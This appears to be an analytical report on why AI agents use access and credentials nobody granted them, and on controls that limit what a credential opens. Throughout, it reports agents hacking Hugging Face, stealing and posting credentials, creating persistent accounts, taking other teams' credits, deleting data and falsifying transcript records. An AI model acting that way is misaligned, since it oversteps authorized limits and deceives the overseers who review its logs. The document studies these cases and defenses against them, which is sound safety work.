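Counting how often agents use access that nobody gave them doesn't explain why they use it. The reason matters for the argument that Omohundro and Bostrom made, because people cite the same incidents in support of three different claims:

| Claim | What it says about the agent | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Task use | It uses access because the task at hand needs it | Use begins when the ordinary route fails and stops when the access no longer helps |
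| Stockpiling | It gains access before any need, because access is useful for many goals | Agents with different tasks acquire access that none of those tasks requires |
| Retention | It keeps access after the task ends | The agent takes steps to preserve the access, or passes up an easy chance to drop it |

Using found credentials to complete a task requires only an agent that is good at the task and gives too little weight to limits. Stockpiling and retaining credentials is much closer to what Omohundro and Bostrom predicted.

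### Task use

Most of the cases fit the explanation that agents use access to complete their tasks. o1-preview turned to the Docker interface after its connection failed. GPT-5.6 Sol copied tokens because a job couldn't read its files, and the agent at PocketOS searched for a token after a credential didn't match.

The Hugging Face attack is far better documented. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, examined about 1,300 transcripts and over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task, because the specified flaw could not be used to exploit the target. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

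According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI reported that 93% of the tasks discussed on the agents' message board came from the hardest 22%. If both percentages are shares of tasks, a task in the hardest 22% was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task.

The agents were partly mistaken about what they needed. Within hours of setting up the board, they could generate the flag for any of their tasks, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. As far as METR understands, OpenAI never implemented that check, so the agents could have just submitted their flags. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack still counts as task use, because the agents were acting on what they believed the task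 required.

### Stockpiling

The case most like stockpiling is one in which an agent posted the credentials of 14 Hugging Face users on a board for other agents. OpenAI doesn't mention the agent making any immediate use of them. But the agents on the board were all trying to pass the same test, so the incident is weak evidence for instrumental convergence.

Agents also sometimes ran experiments that risked failing their own task to produce information for the group. We wouldn't expect this if they used resources only to complete their own tasks. However, some of these agents believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway because they had already seen a flag, so they thought they had little to lose.

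An agent can also end up with surplus credentials through carelessness, as in the NordLayer case. *SNARE* (2026), which generates test scenarios for overeager behavior, includes an ordinary data-migration task in which all four of the agent and model combinations shown wrote production credentials to files on disk, when they only had to refer to them through environment variables. Nothing in the task suggests that the agents were saving the credentials for future use, though someone who later found the files might suspect it.

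A test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows that agents sometimes overstep even when they could complete a task as intended. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that AISI ran seven models 122 times on a cybersecurity challenge and found 19 actions outside the test's scope, in 10 runs. Nine of those runs used Claude Mythos 5 and one used GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, the agents could have completed the task as intended, but they may still have overstepped to help complete it, since the intended route may have been slow or difficult. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards, and some of its prompts were misconfigured.

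### Retention

The o1-preview episode can't test retention, because OpenAI's account ends when the agent reads the flag.

In late June, during the Hugging Face incident, an agent used an administrator token for OpenAI's package server to create a persistent user account there. Agents also installed plugins that gave them lasting control of the server. In the AISI test, agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse.

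A language-model agent normally gains nothing from access that outlasts its session, because the agent will not be there to use it. Later agents can benefit, and OpenAI's agents knew that other agents existed. Creating a lasting account is also a standard step in human break-ins, so an agent trained on descriptions of hacking might do it by habit. In a hacking test that runs for days, a lasting account is useful for the task itself.

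Failing to clean up is even weaker evidence of instrumental resource use. In Lim and Neo's experiments, GPT-5.6 Terra left a file unlocked after editing it, while DeepSeek V4 Pro switched back from a colleague's account after opening the pull request. Neither model had any further use for the access, so the difference could easily be one of tidiness.

### Four explanations

Researchers and developers have suggested several reasons why agents use found access:

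- **Means-end reasoning.** The agent works out that the access would help it reach the assigned goal.
- **Imitation.** The agent does what administrators usually do in the text it learned from. OpenAI's description of the o1-preview episode as ordinary troubleshooting suggests this. Summerfield and colleagues add that training data also describes how people scheme to get resources and power, which a model could copy too.
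- **Training for completion and persistence.** Developers reward agents for finishing long tasks, which strengthens whatever behavior gets them finished. Moonshot AI suspects this of its own model, Kimi K3. According to Lim and Neo, the company describes the model as excessively proactive when it meets minor problems or unclear instructions, and speculates that training on long tasks is the cause.
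- **A mistaken view of what was authorized.** The agent thinks it may use the access. Qu and colleagues describe overeager actions in these terms, as a problem of authorization that arises because users rarely list what is off limits.

These explanations can all be true at once. Training may be what taught an agent to reason from means to ends, for example, and a mistaken view of its authority explains why nothing held the agent back but not why it wanted the access. They still lead to different predictions:

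| Explanation | If the access is useless for the task | If the ordinary route is blocked | If a clear rule forbids the access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means-end reasoning | Use almost stops | Use rises sharply | Use falls if the agent gives the rule enough weight |
| Imitation | Use continues where administrators would try it routinely | Use rises where administrators would look for another login | Use falls if the agent copies careful administrators |
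| Training for completion and persistence | Use is rare | Use rises, most of all in models trained on long tasks | Use may continue |
| Mistaken authorization | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Use stops |

### What rules and labels reveal

A written rule stopped DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra from bypassing file locks. The models may have bypassed the locks because they thought they were allowed to change the file, or they may have suspected the locks were deliberate but not cared until somebody wrote a rule. This experiment can't separate the two explanations because a rule is both information and an order. The "Scope of consent" section that Qu and colleagues added to their prompts has the same problem.

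*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested agents on tasks they could complete with any of several tools, some more powerful than others. Showing agents how much privilege each tool carried, without telling them which to prefer, made them less likely to choose an unnecessarily powerful one too soon. This held for every model that did so at a measurable rate. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. Some overreach therefore comes from not knowing how much privilege a tool carries, although the labels worked more consistently when the prompt also told the agent to prefer the least powerful tool.

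This result is also evidence against the idea that agents want power for its own sake. If they did, they would choose the most powerful tool more often once a label identified it. An earlier study, *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), found that many widely used models pick tools with more privilege than they need, or switch to them after a temporary failure, but did not establish why. The labeling result suggests that these models mostly don't notice the extra power or don't care about it.

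Ignorance doesn't explain every case, because Kimi K3 sometimes got around file locks despite the rule. In another of Lim and Neo's scenarios, the user only asked questions, but Kimi K3 changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, compared with 15 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 6 for GPT-5.6 Terra. The count includes harmless edits, such as changes to comments. This pattern fits Moonshot's suspicion, but a comparison of three models can't confirm it, especially as the other two developers probably train on long tasks as well. Persistence also doesn't always lead to overreach, as Claude Haiku 4.5 showed.

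Agents that joined the Hugging Face attack often recognized that it was outside their assigned tasks, according to METR's report. At least one agent refused and called the activity malicious, according to a paraphrase of its reasoning on the report's LessWrong forum page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*.

Training may have contributed here too. OpenAI says the agents that built a new message board in July had been trained while the first one existed. If using the board helped agents earn a reward in any of those training runs, training would have reinforced its use. METR has called for investigations into root causes after such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, one of METR's questions is whether developers can trace the behavior to particular training runs.

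### An experiment that varied usefulness

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tested several of these predictions in *Instrumental Choices*. They built seven tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. In one, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could use a more privileged account that wasn't assigned to it. In another, a cloud service was short of money, and the agent could take credits from another team. Ten models attempted eight versions of each task three times, for 1,680 runs in total.

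Agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Five of the versions matter most here. The published percentages imply the counts for the vague and permitted versions:

| Rule about the shortcut | Does it help with the task? | Official route | Runs in which agents took it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | Yes | Open | 4 of 210 |
| Vague | Yes | Open | 14 of 210 |
| Permitted | Yes | Open | 17 of 210 |
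| Permitted | No | Open | 1 of 210 |
| Forbidden | Yes | Blocked | 37 of 210 |

The comparison between the two permitted versions is the most informative. When the shortcut was no longer useful, agents almost never took it, as means-end reasoning predicts. Agents that copied administrators by rote would have kept trying it. Agents that stockpiled access would also have taken it, since it was allowed and might be useful later. However, one case in 210 is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Some of the shortcuts, such as overriding a maintenance control, also don't provide anything an agent could stockpile.

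Agents also took the useful shortcut about four times as often when it was allowed, so at least some of them understood the rule and followed it.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the 86 cases and judged that in 83 of them the agent took the shortcut in order to complete its task. In 74 of those 83, it had tried the official route first.

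Telling the agent that success was critical made no difference. This is consistent with means-end reasoning, because the official route was open in those runs and agents nearly always succeeded with it. The shortcut could do little to improve their chances, however much success mattered.

The averages don't show how much the models differed. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. When the official route was blocked in the cloud budget task, GLM-5.1 took the other team's credits, while GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

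In a follow-up with the two Gemini models and a blocked route, agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Reminding them of the policy, stating the limit in the prompt, and giving them an approved way to report that they were stuck each reduced this to 4 of 18. The last change gave agents another way to finish without telling them anything new about the shortcut.

### How commentators read the incidents

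Much of the public argument has been about the word "rogue". Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* quotes Alan Woodward, a visiting professor of cybersecurity at the University of Surrey, as saying that the agent had not gone rogue, but had done what it was asked and cheated. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, thinks the word fits if it means behavior far outside what OpenAI intended, rather than that the model had malicious goals of its own. He disagrees that the agent merely did as it was told, because hacking another company was clearly not an acceptable way to do the task.

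The two views are closer than they sound, since neither claims that the agent had its own agenda. They disagree about whether an instruction covers every method that would fulfill it. Hobbhahn seems right that it doesn't, because an engineer who asks for a repair hasn't approved the use of access that nobody granted.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, told Scientific American that the behavior has roots in an older machine-learning problem, in which systems find shortcuts that technically achieve a goal but defeat its purpose. She objects to the word "rogue" because it can hide human decisions, such as building agents to hack and placing them in flawed environments. In the same article, Hobbhahn stresses that agents from several developers repeatedly chose unauthorized routes when these looked useful, even though the companies have strong commercial reasons to prevent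 it. The two points are compatible, since a long-standing problem can also be hard to fix.

Some security writers leave the agent's aims out altogether. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) traces five incidents to four kinds of failure:

- credentials that the agent can read and anyone can use
- safeguards that run inside the agent they are supposed to control
- credentials with too broad a scope
- services that can't tell an agent's actions from its user's

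*Who Approved This?* (2026), a study of coding agents at a financial technology startup, concludes that agents there ran into existing weaknesses more often but didn't create new kinds of control failure.

This is a good explanation of why access was available, but it can't explain why GLM-5.1 took the credits and GPT-5.5 left them alone, since both had the same environment and permissions. Forrester, a research firm that advises companies on security, argues that the Hugging Face agents' intent matters more than their techniques, and that a benchmark that rewards success without penalizing overstepping gives a model a strong incentive to look for unintended routes. OpenAI itself concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

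Others see early signs of power-seeking. OpenAI used that term for the o1-preview episode in 2024, though it also called the behavior benign. In the subtitle of her personal essay *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, calls the later attack a major warning shot and possibly the last. Hundreds of agents that coordinate an attack are dangerous even if they are only trying to get a passing score, so one can share her alarm without believing that the agents were seeking power.

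### Inferring motives from anecdotes

Summerfield and colleagues object to how researchers infer motives from striking examples. They want each study to state a more ordinary explanation and include a control condition that could rule it out. In the o1-preview case, a single transcript can't rule out that the model was doing ordinary troubleshooting.

They also warn that stories lose important details as people retell them. In a famous example, GPT-4 deceived a TaskRabbit worker into solving a CAPTCHA. People who cite it often omit that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser.

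A model's written reasoning doesn't establish its motives either. Summerfield and colleagues call it suggestive but think it may reflect only part of what produces the behavior. METR found that agents in the Hugging Face transcripts had learned to make one command appear in the record in place of another. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated were falsified in places, always on a small scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5.6*, objects to OpenAI's practice of judging misalignment by a model's reasoning. He worries that relying on signs of guilt will produce models that hide those signs or don't recognize what they are doing.

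Defenders of this research mostly accept that controls are needed to establish how likely a behavior is, but they argue that one clear case is enough to refute the claim that a model always stays within its instructions. Summerfield and colleagues reply with the example of a tennis player who wrongly calls a serve out. One bad call doesn't show whether the player was cheating or made a mistake. Defenders are less willing to give up words such as "want" and "believe" than to accept controls. Their reason is that deception, for example, means getting someone to believe what the deceiver does not, so it can't be defined without attributing beliefs.

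About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, but they read each other's messages and assigned each other work, so they are not 700 independent observations. The experiment by Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues involved far fewer shortcuts, but it is better evidence about the agents' motives because the runs were separate and the researchers changed one condition at a time.

### Does the motive matter?

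Two agents with the same access can reach the same things, so the worst that either could do is the same. Losing data also matters about as much to customers whether or not the agent misread its instructions. An administrator who plans for the worst case can therefore decide what a token should open without settling why an agent acts as it does.

The agent's motive does affect how often harm occurs and which remedies work. In the earlier example, a company runs 10,000 sessions a month, and the agent's own login fails in 100 of them. One agent uses a found token in 20% of those 100 sessions and never in the others. Another takes tokens in 0.2% of all sessions, whether it needs them or not. Each causes 20 incidents a month. If the company repairs half of the broken logins, the first agent causes 10 incidents a month and the second still causes 20.

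A clear rule helps if the agent misunderstood its authority, and an approved way to report a problem helps if it was stuck. Neither would do much to stop an agent that collects access for later use. Summerfield and colleagues make a related point about scheming, that a model that could do harm but has no tendency to do so poses a different order of risk because people can tell it what to do.

Retained access also changes what agents can reach. If an agent leaves behind a working account, the next agent starts with more access, even if an administrator has since cancelled the original token.

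### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Researchers could use the shop to test the three claims. They would put a cloud token where the agent is likely to see it, then vary what the token is good for:

1. The repair is impossible without the token.
2. The token makes the repair faster, but the agent can manage without it.
3. The token is useless for the repair but opens many other systems.
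4. A harmless string of similar length takes the token's place.

If agents are stockpiling, they should save the token in condition 3 more often than the string in condition 4. If they save both equally often, they are probably just keeping notes. To test for convergence, the researchers would repeat the experiment with unrelated tasks, such as translating a manual.

After the repair, the agent would get another task and a chance to save notes for later sessions. The researchers would then check whether it had stored the token, created a new one or declined an offer to hand it back. They would also need to count other leftovers, such as temporary files, because retention would be supported as the explanation only if the agent tended to keep credentials in particular, rather than leaving everything behind.

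Agents may use other people's logins because they mistakenly believe they are authorized to. A test of this explanation should change what the agent knows without adding a rule. *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026) does this by keeping the credential the same and changing only the wording that indicates its owner. Its agents work in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, with a shared memory that contains the logins of 99 users. If the explanation is right, identifying the owner more clearly should reduce misuse.

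To test the role of training, researchers need versions of one model from before and after its training on long tasks, which usually only the developer has. To test imitation, they could build a fault that an administrator's usual fix won't solve but an unusual one will. Lim and Neo's transcripts already contain hints. Models typically began with the standard command for changing a file's permissions, which fits habit. But one run of Kimi K3 tried six ways around the block, and DeepSeek V4 Pro once copied a locked file and deleted the original. Inventing new methods after the usual one fails looks more like means-end reasoning.

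Parts of this program exist. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues varied usefulness, permission and need, and in the studies of tool privileges, agents had access to more power than their tasks required. The least tested part is whether agents keep access after they finish a task. One of the seven tasks in *Instrumental Choices* comes close to testing this, because its shortcut is to leave hidden notes for future sessions. But the notes were a way to do the assigned work, and the experiment didn't check whether agents kept access afterward. That task and three others, including the one with the more privileged account, produced only 13 of the 86 cases.

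Such a test would have to be large. If agents kept an unneeded token in 0.5% of runs, researchers would need about 600 runs per model to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

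## Limiting what a credential opens

In the five-resource example, token 1 leads from the repository to the build system, and token 2 leads from there to the cloud account, the database and its backup. Some of the usual protective measures break this chain, and others leave it intact:

| Measure | What the agent can still change | Reachable configurations |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five resources | 32 |
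| Cancel token 1 | Repository | 2 |
| Cancel token 2 | Repository, build system | 4 |
| Make token 1 read-only | Everything except the build system | 16 |
| Limit token 2 to the database | Repository, build system, database | 8 |
| Bind token 1 to a key on a developer's laptop | Repository | 2 |
| Bind token 2 to a key inside the build system | All five resources | 32 |
| Keep both tokens in a broker that forwards every request | All five resources | 32 |
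| Keep both tokens in a broker that forwards only requests to the build system | Repository, build system | 4 |

A broker is a program that holds a credential and adds it to the agent's requests, so that the agent never sees it.

### Removing secrets and narrowing scopes

An administrator can keep most secrets away from an agent by starting it in a fresh container that receives only the settings its task needs. Cancelling a token at the provider is more thorough than deleting the file that contains it, because copies in old versions and forks stop working too. Neither measure helps with a token that everyone has forgotten. Either can also make the task impossible. For example, an agent can't finish a repair that requires a new build if it loses the only token that gives it access to the build system.

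How much a narrower scope helps depends on which permission the administrator removes. If token 1 is read-only, the agent can still read token 2 in the build system and use it, so half of the 32 configurations remain. Letting token 1 start builds but not read the build system's secrets would be better, because at most 4 would remain. Limiting token 2 to the database leaves 8, none of which include changes to both the database and its backup.

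### Short lifetimes and revocation

If token 1 expired before the agent started, the agent can reach 2 configurations. If the token has an hour left, the agent can probably still reach all 32, because agents work quickly (the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds).

Short lifetimes help most against forgotten tokens. GitGuardian found that most of the secrets it had confirmed as valid in 2022 still worked in 2026. If a developer pastes a one-hour token into a comment, the token will almost certainly be useless to an agent that reads the comment three years later. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, point out that GitHub can already issue apps tokens that expire after an hour and work only for named repositories and permissions. But the program that requests these tokens needs a longer-lived credential, and an agent that can read that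 credential can request new tokens for itself.

Revocation has a similar gap. According to Parkinson and colleagues, it takes time to reach every service, services may have cached the result of an earlier validity check, and requests already under way still go through. Revocation also doesn't undo earlier actions, so if the agent has already changed the database, cancelling token 2 only prevents further changes.

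### Binding a token to its holder

A bound token works only with a private key. If token 1 is bound to a key on a developer's laptop, the copy in the repository is useless to the agent. Binding token 2 to a key inside the build system protects it much less, because an agent that can change the build system can probably run a program there that uses the key to sign requests.

The *Agent Authenticator* (November 2026) is a design that moves the keys out of the agent's reach. A separate program, running outside the agent's account or sandbox, keeps them in secure hardware from which nobody can copy them. It has a different key for each service and works as follows:

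1. A person signs a mandate with a passkey, a key on her phone or computer that replaces a password. The mandate lists the services and actions the agent may use, when this permission ends, and which actions need fresh approval.
2. When the agent wants to use a service, the harness takes the service's address from the live connection. The model can't substitute another address.
3. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate and signs it. If the action needs fresh approval, it first sends a summary to the person's own device.
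4. The service checks the signature and the mandate, then issues a short-lived token bound to the agent's key.

In the shop, a mandate would show the cloud provider at least part of what the task authorizes. For example, it could permit restarts on staging and require approval for any password change.

Nobody has built the full system or measured how it performs. Its designer, an independent researcher, compared it with five past incidents and, by his own assessment, it would have blocked three and contained the other two. He acknowledges that most desktop operating systems can't prove which program asked for a signature, and that people may approve requests without reading them. Old tokens in files also remain a problem because they keep working until somebody cancels them.

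### Brokers and the confused deputy

With a broker, the agent never holds the token, so it can't print the token in a log, copy it to another machine as GPT-5.6 Sol did, or save it for a later session. The shop can also cut off access in one place. But a broker that forwards every request still leaves all 32 configurations reachable. If the count also includes which tokens the agent has read, the broker reduces the total from 38 to 32, but that reduction reflects only a change in what the agent knows.

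Parkinson and colleagues define an agent's effective authority as every operation it can cause surrounding systems to perform, directly or through a credential or tool server it can reach. By this definition, a token held by a broker counts as much as one in the agent's prompt.

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the standard account of what can go wrong, tells a "nearly true" story from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. A compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. It recorded statistics about its use in a file there, so the company had given it permission to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing file.

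Users could tell the compiler where to write debugging information, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler had permission to write there, so the operating system let it open the file, and the debugging information replaced the billing data. Hardy doesn't say whether the user meant any harm, but the data would have been overwritten either way.

Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and its own permission for SYSX. It was supposed to use the user's authority for debugging output and its own for statistics, but had no way to tell the operating system which one it was using. Checking file names would not have solved this, because users sometimes had good reasons to name files in other directories, and the compiler's developers could not have known which files would turn out to be sensitive. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose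 between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

The broker in the shop can make the same mistake. Suppose it holds token 2, and the agent asks it to reset the password on the billing database, which the agent believes only staging uses. The broker adds the token, the cloud provider accepts the request because the broker has permission, and production goes down. No one checks whether the engineer authorized a change to production. A rule that rejects requests containing the word "production" wouldn't help, because staging and production share a database server and the request may not mention either.

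Hardy's remedy was to have the user pass the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name. In the shop, the engineer could give the agent a capability for the staging deployment alone, and the broker would use that capability instead of its own authority. A request to change anything else would fail. But the engineer has to know in advance that access to staging will be enough.

### Why least privilege is hard for agents

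Under the principle of least privilege, which dates from 1975, every program and every user should operate with only the privileges needed to complete the job. Its main purpose was to limit the damage from accidents and errors. That suits agents well, since much of the harm they have done with found credentials seems to have come from mistakes.

Companies rarely follow the principle of least privilege, even for ordinary software. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's analysis in which cloud identities used only 1% of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8% of 447,000 automated GitHub workflows had more privileges than they needed.

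The permissions an agent needs also change from task to task. In one example from Parkinson and colleagues, a user connects a coding assistant to GitHub with a broad access token. The token gives the assistant around 40 tools that work in any repository the user can access, including 16 that can make changes. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarize the open issues of one repository. A token limited to reading that repository would be enough, but the user might next ask it to fix a failing build, which requires changing code.

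The permissions an agent needs can also change within a single task. Suppose the billing program's failure has ten possible causes, and repairing each takes a different permission. The agent finds out which one it needs only after it has begun to investigate, so to cover every case the engineer has to grant all ten in advance, although the repair will use only one.

One compromise is to give an agent little access and have it ask for more. Parkinson and colleagues report that users of one company's coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests. Most of those requests may have been reasonable, so the figure doesn't prove that users were careless, but someone who approves almost every request may well approve a dangerous one.

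Parkinson and colleagues (October 2026) propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent's permissions expand for a task and then shrink back. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions. It can lease others from an envelope that its owner has defined, and each lease expires. The company's security staff also set a ceiling, which consists of forbidden operations and forbidden combinations. Every leased permission uses up points for as long as the agent holds it:

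points per minute = s × (h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + …)

Here w is the power of a permission, for example 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor h starts at 1 and grows if the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor s grows as the session gets closer to a forbidden combination. The main example of such a combination comes from Meta's Agents Rule of Two, which says a session should not have all three of untrusted input, sensitive data, and the ability to change things or communicate with the outside. With one of these properties, s is 1.5. With two, s is 3, and the system refuses any request that would add the third.

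Suppose the agent must fix a failing build in a public repository. Strangers can comment there, so the session already includes untrusted input, and reading the code uses 1.5 points per minute. Writing to a public repository adds an outside channel, which raises s to 3. Reading and writing together then use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 points per minute, or 14 after a small increase in h. If the agent reads for 6 minutes, reads and writes for another 6, and then gives up both permissions, it uses 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 points. Leasing both for 20 minutes at the start would use 240.

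The agent in this example has a budget of 600 points, which refills at 5 points per minute. If the points run out, the agent loses all its leased permissions. The model receives the number of points each tool uses before it chooses one, so it could plan to use fewer. Nobody has tested whether models would do this. Parkinson and colleagues ran only a short simulation, with numbers chosen to illustrate the idea.

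The budget limits how long an agent holds power, which is a poor measure of the harm it can do. An agent with administrator rights for the nine seconds of the PocketOS deletion would use only about 2 points of the budget if s were 1.5. The ceiling therefore has to rule out irreversible actions, and in the paper's example it forbids deletion. But a ceiling also blocks some legitimate work. An agent that has read public comments and private code could not then publish any of that code at its owner's request unless the owner made an exception.

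A found credential also undermines the whole scheme, because its guarantees assume that the agent can act only through the program that issues permissions. Parkinson and colleagues call this their most demanding assumption. If someone has left token 1 in the repository, the program might record that the agent can reach 2 configurations when it can actually reach 32.

### Authorizing operations instead of tools

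OAuth limits a token by its scope. In *Beyond OAuth*, Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue that scopes limit the wrong thing. If a user asks her agent to send Bob $100, her bank can ask whether the agent may make transfers, but the resulting scope doesn't limit the amount to $100 or the recipient to Bob. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests allows exact values, but they must be known when the user gives approval, which is impossible if the amount depends on something the agent has yet to look up.

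Their system, PAuth (March 2026), derives the permitted calls from the task itself. Suppose the user writes that if her Citi credit card balance is over $1,000, the agent should pay a quarter of it from her Chase account. PAuth then works as follows:

1. The user signs this text, and the agent's software sends it to both banks.
2. At each bank, a language model translates the text into a short program. Ordinary software then works out from the program which calls the bank should expect.
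3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200, with a signed record of where the number came from.
4. The agent asks Chase to pay Citi $300 and attaches the record. Chase checks the signature, does the calculation itself and makes the payment. If the agent had asked for $301, or named another recipient, Chase would have asked the user first.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth with 100 tasks and 634 calls that deviated from them, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. When the tasks spelled out every detail, PAuth let the agent complete all 100 without prompting the user. With the original wording, the agent completed 71 without a prompt. PAuth prompted the user on the other 29 because they left something open, such as who should receive a message.

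PAuth also stopped all 634 deviating calls. When it stops a call, it asks the user, who can still approve it. PAuth never refuses a call outright, although the paper describes these calls as blocked. How much this protects users therefore depends on how carefully they read the questions, which at least include the exact amount and recipient.

The translation costs between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task. Services also have to install PAuth or use a trusted proxy, and they receive the full text of the user's task. An error in the translation usually leads to an unnecessary question, though it could in principle authorize a wrong call.

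PAuth suits tasks whose steps follow from the request, such as payments. The engineer asked the agent to find out why staging was failing and fix it, without saying which setting to change. PAuth treats anything the agent's model has to decide along the way as an unknown value that no call can match, so most steps of a repair would probably need the user's approval. Several of the incidents involving found credentials began with this kind of open-ended task.

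### Checking each action before it runs

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, May 2026) puts the check between the agent and its tools, so the services don't have to change. The guard reduces each tool call to a standard description of the kind of action, its target, what it would change, and which document or tool result prompted it. It then compares this description with the authority that the user's task and the company's policies provide. Text the agent has read can inform its plans but can't add to that authority.

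For sensitive actions, the guard also estimates the risk before deciding. It can allow the action, ask the user, run the action in a sandbox or block it, among other options. It keeps a record of earlier steps because two actions that look harmless separately can be dangerous together, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network.

Qin and colleagues tested the guard on two sets of tasks. One, DTAP-150, has 100 malicious tasks and 50 legitimate ones in areas such as finance, law and coding. The guard stopped most of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, but it also got in the way of legitimate work:

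| Model | Attacks that succeeded without the guard | With it | Legitimate tasks completed without the guard | With it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 6% | 94% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7% | 1% | 90% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 22% | 4% | 86% | 75% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 27% | 3% | 90% | 78% |

With two rival defenses, agents completed fewer legitimate tasks than with the guard, between 42% and 60%. The guard reduced legitimate task completion less on the other set, AgentTrap, which has 50 legitimate tasks and 91 attacks through add-on skills and helper files. With Sonnet 4.6, it cut successful attacks from 36.3% to 5.5%, while completed legitimate tasks fell from 88% to 84%.

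Whether the guard is worth using depends on how common attacks are. Suppose one task in a thousand contains an attack. At the DTAP-150 rates for Sonnet 4.6, over about 17,000 tasks the guard would prevent one successful attack and cause about 3,000 legitimate tasks to fail. A bank might accept this for large payments, but few companies would accept it for routine coding.

Qin and colleagues also put the guard's policy into GPT-5.4-mini's prompt without enforcing it. Successful attacks fell from 22% to 17%, and the agent completed as many legitimate tasks as before. The full guard reduced successful attacks to 4%. Lim and Neo's written rule about locked files worked much better than the prompt policy, but it named a specific action, and no attacker was trying to persuade the agent to break it.

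None of these tests covers an agent that uses a found token to finish its user's task. The guard's comparison of each action with the task should apply there too, but its remaining failures on AgentTrap suggest that it might miss such cases. There, 17 attacks still succeeded against the two GPT models, and in 11 of them the guard had not recognized the decisive action as dangerous. Qin and colleagues describe the hard cases as steps that look compatible with the task but exceed the user's authority. Resetting a production password to repair staging would be a similar step.

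The guard can also check only the actions it sees. If a tool server does something beyond the call it received, or a script runs outside the guard's control, the guard can't intervene.

### Guidance from NIST and industry

NIST published the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* in February 2026 and accepted comments until April 2. NIST asked organizations how they use agents, what new problems agents create, and which standards and technologies they rely on to control agents' access. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* (2026), NIST wants to run a demonstration with commercially available products and turn the results into a practical guide.

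The paper received over 600 formal responses, according to the description of *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a November talk about NIST's next steps. NIST has released a summary of the comments and plans to release more material on a rolling basis, according to its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. The page lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", so a finished guide still seems some way off.

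Parkinson and colleagues report that industry guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity with a specific scope. In the shop, an administrator could then cancel the agent's access without locking the engineer out, and the logs would show whether the agent or the engineer had reset a password. Someone would still have to decide what the agent's account may do before anyone knows what is wrong with the billing program.
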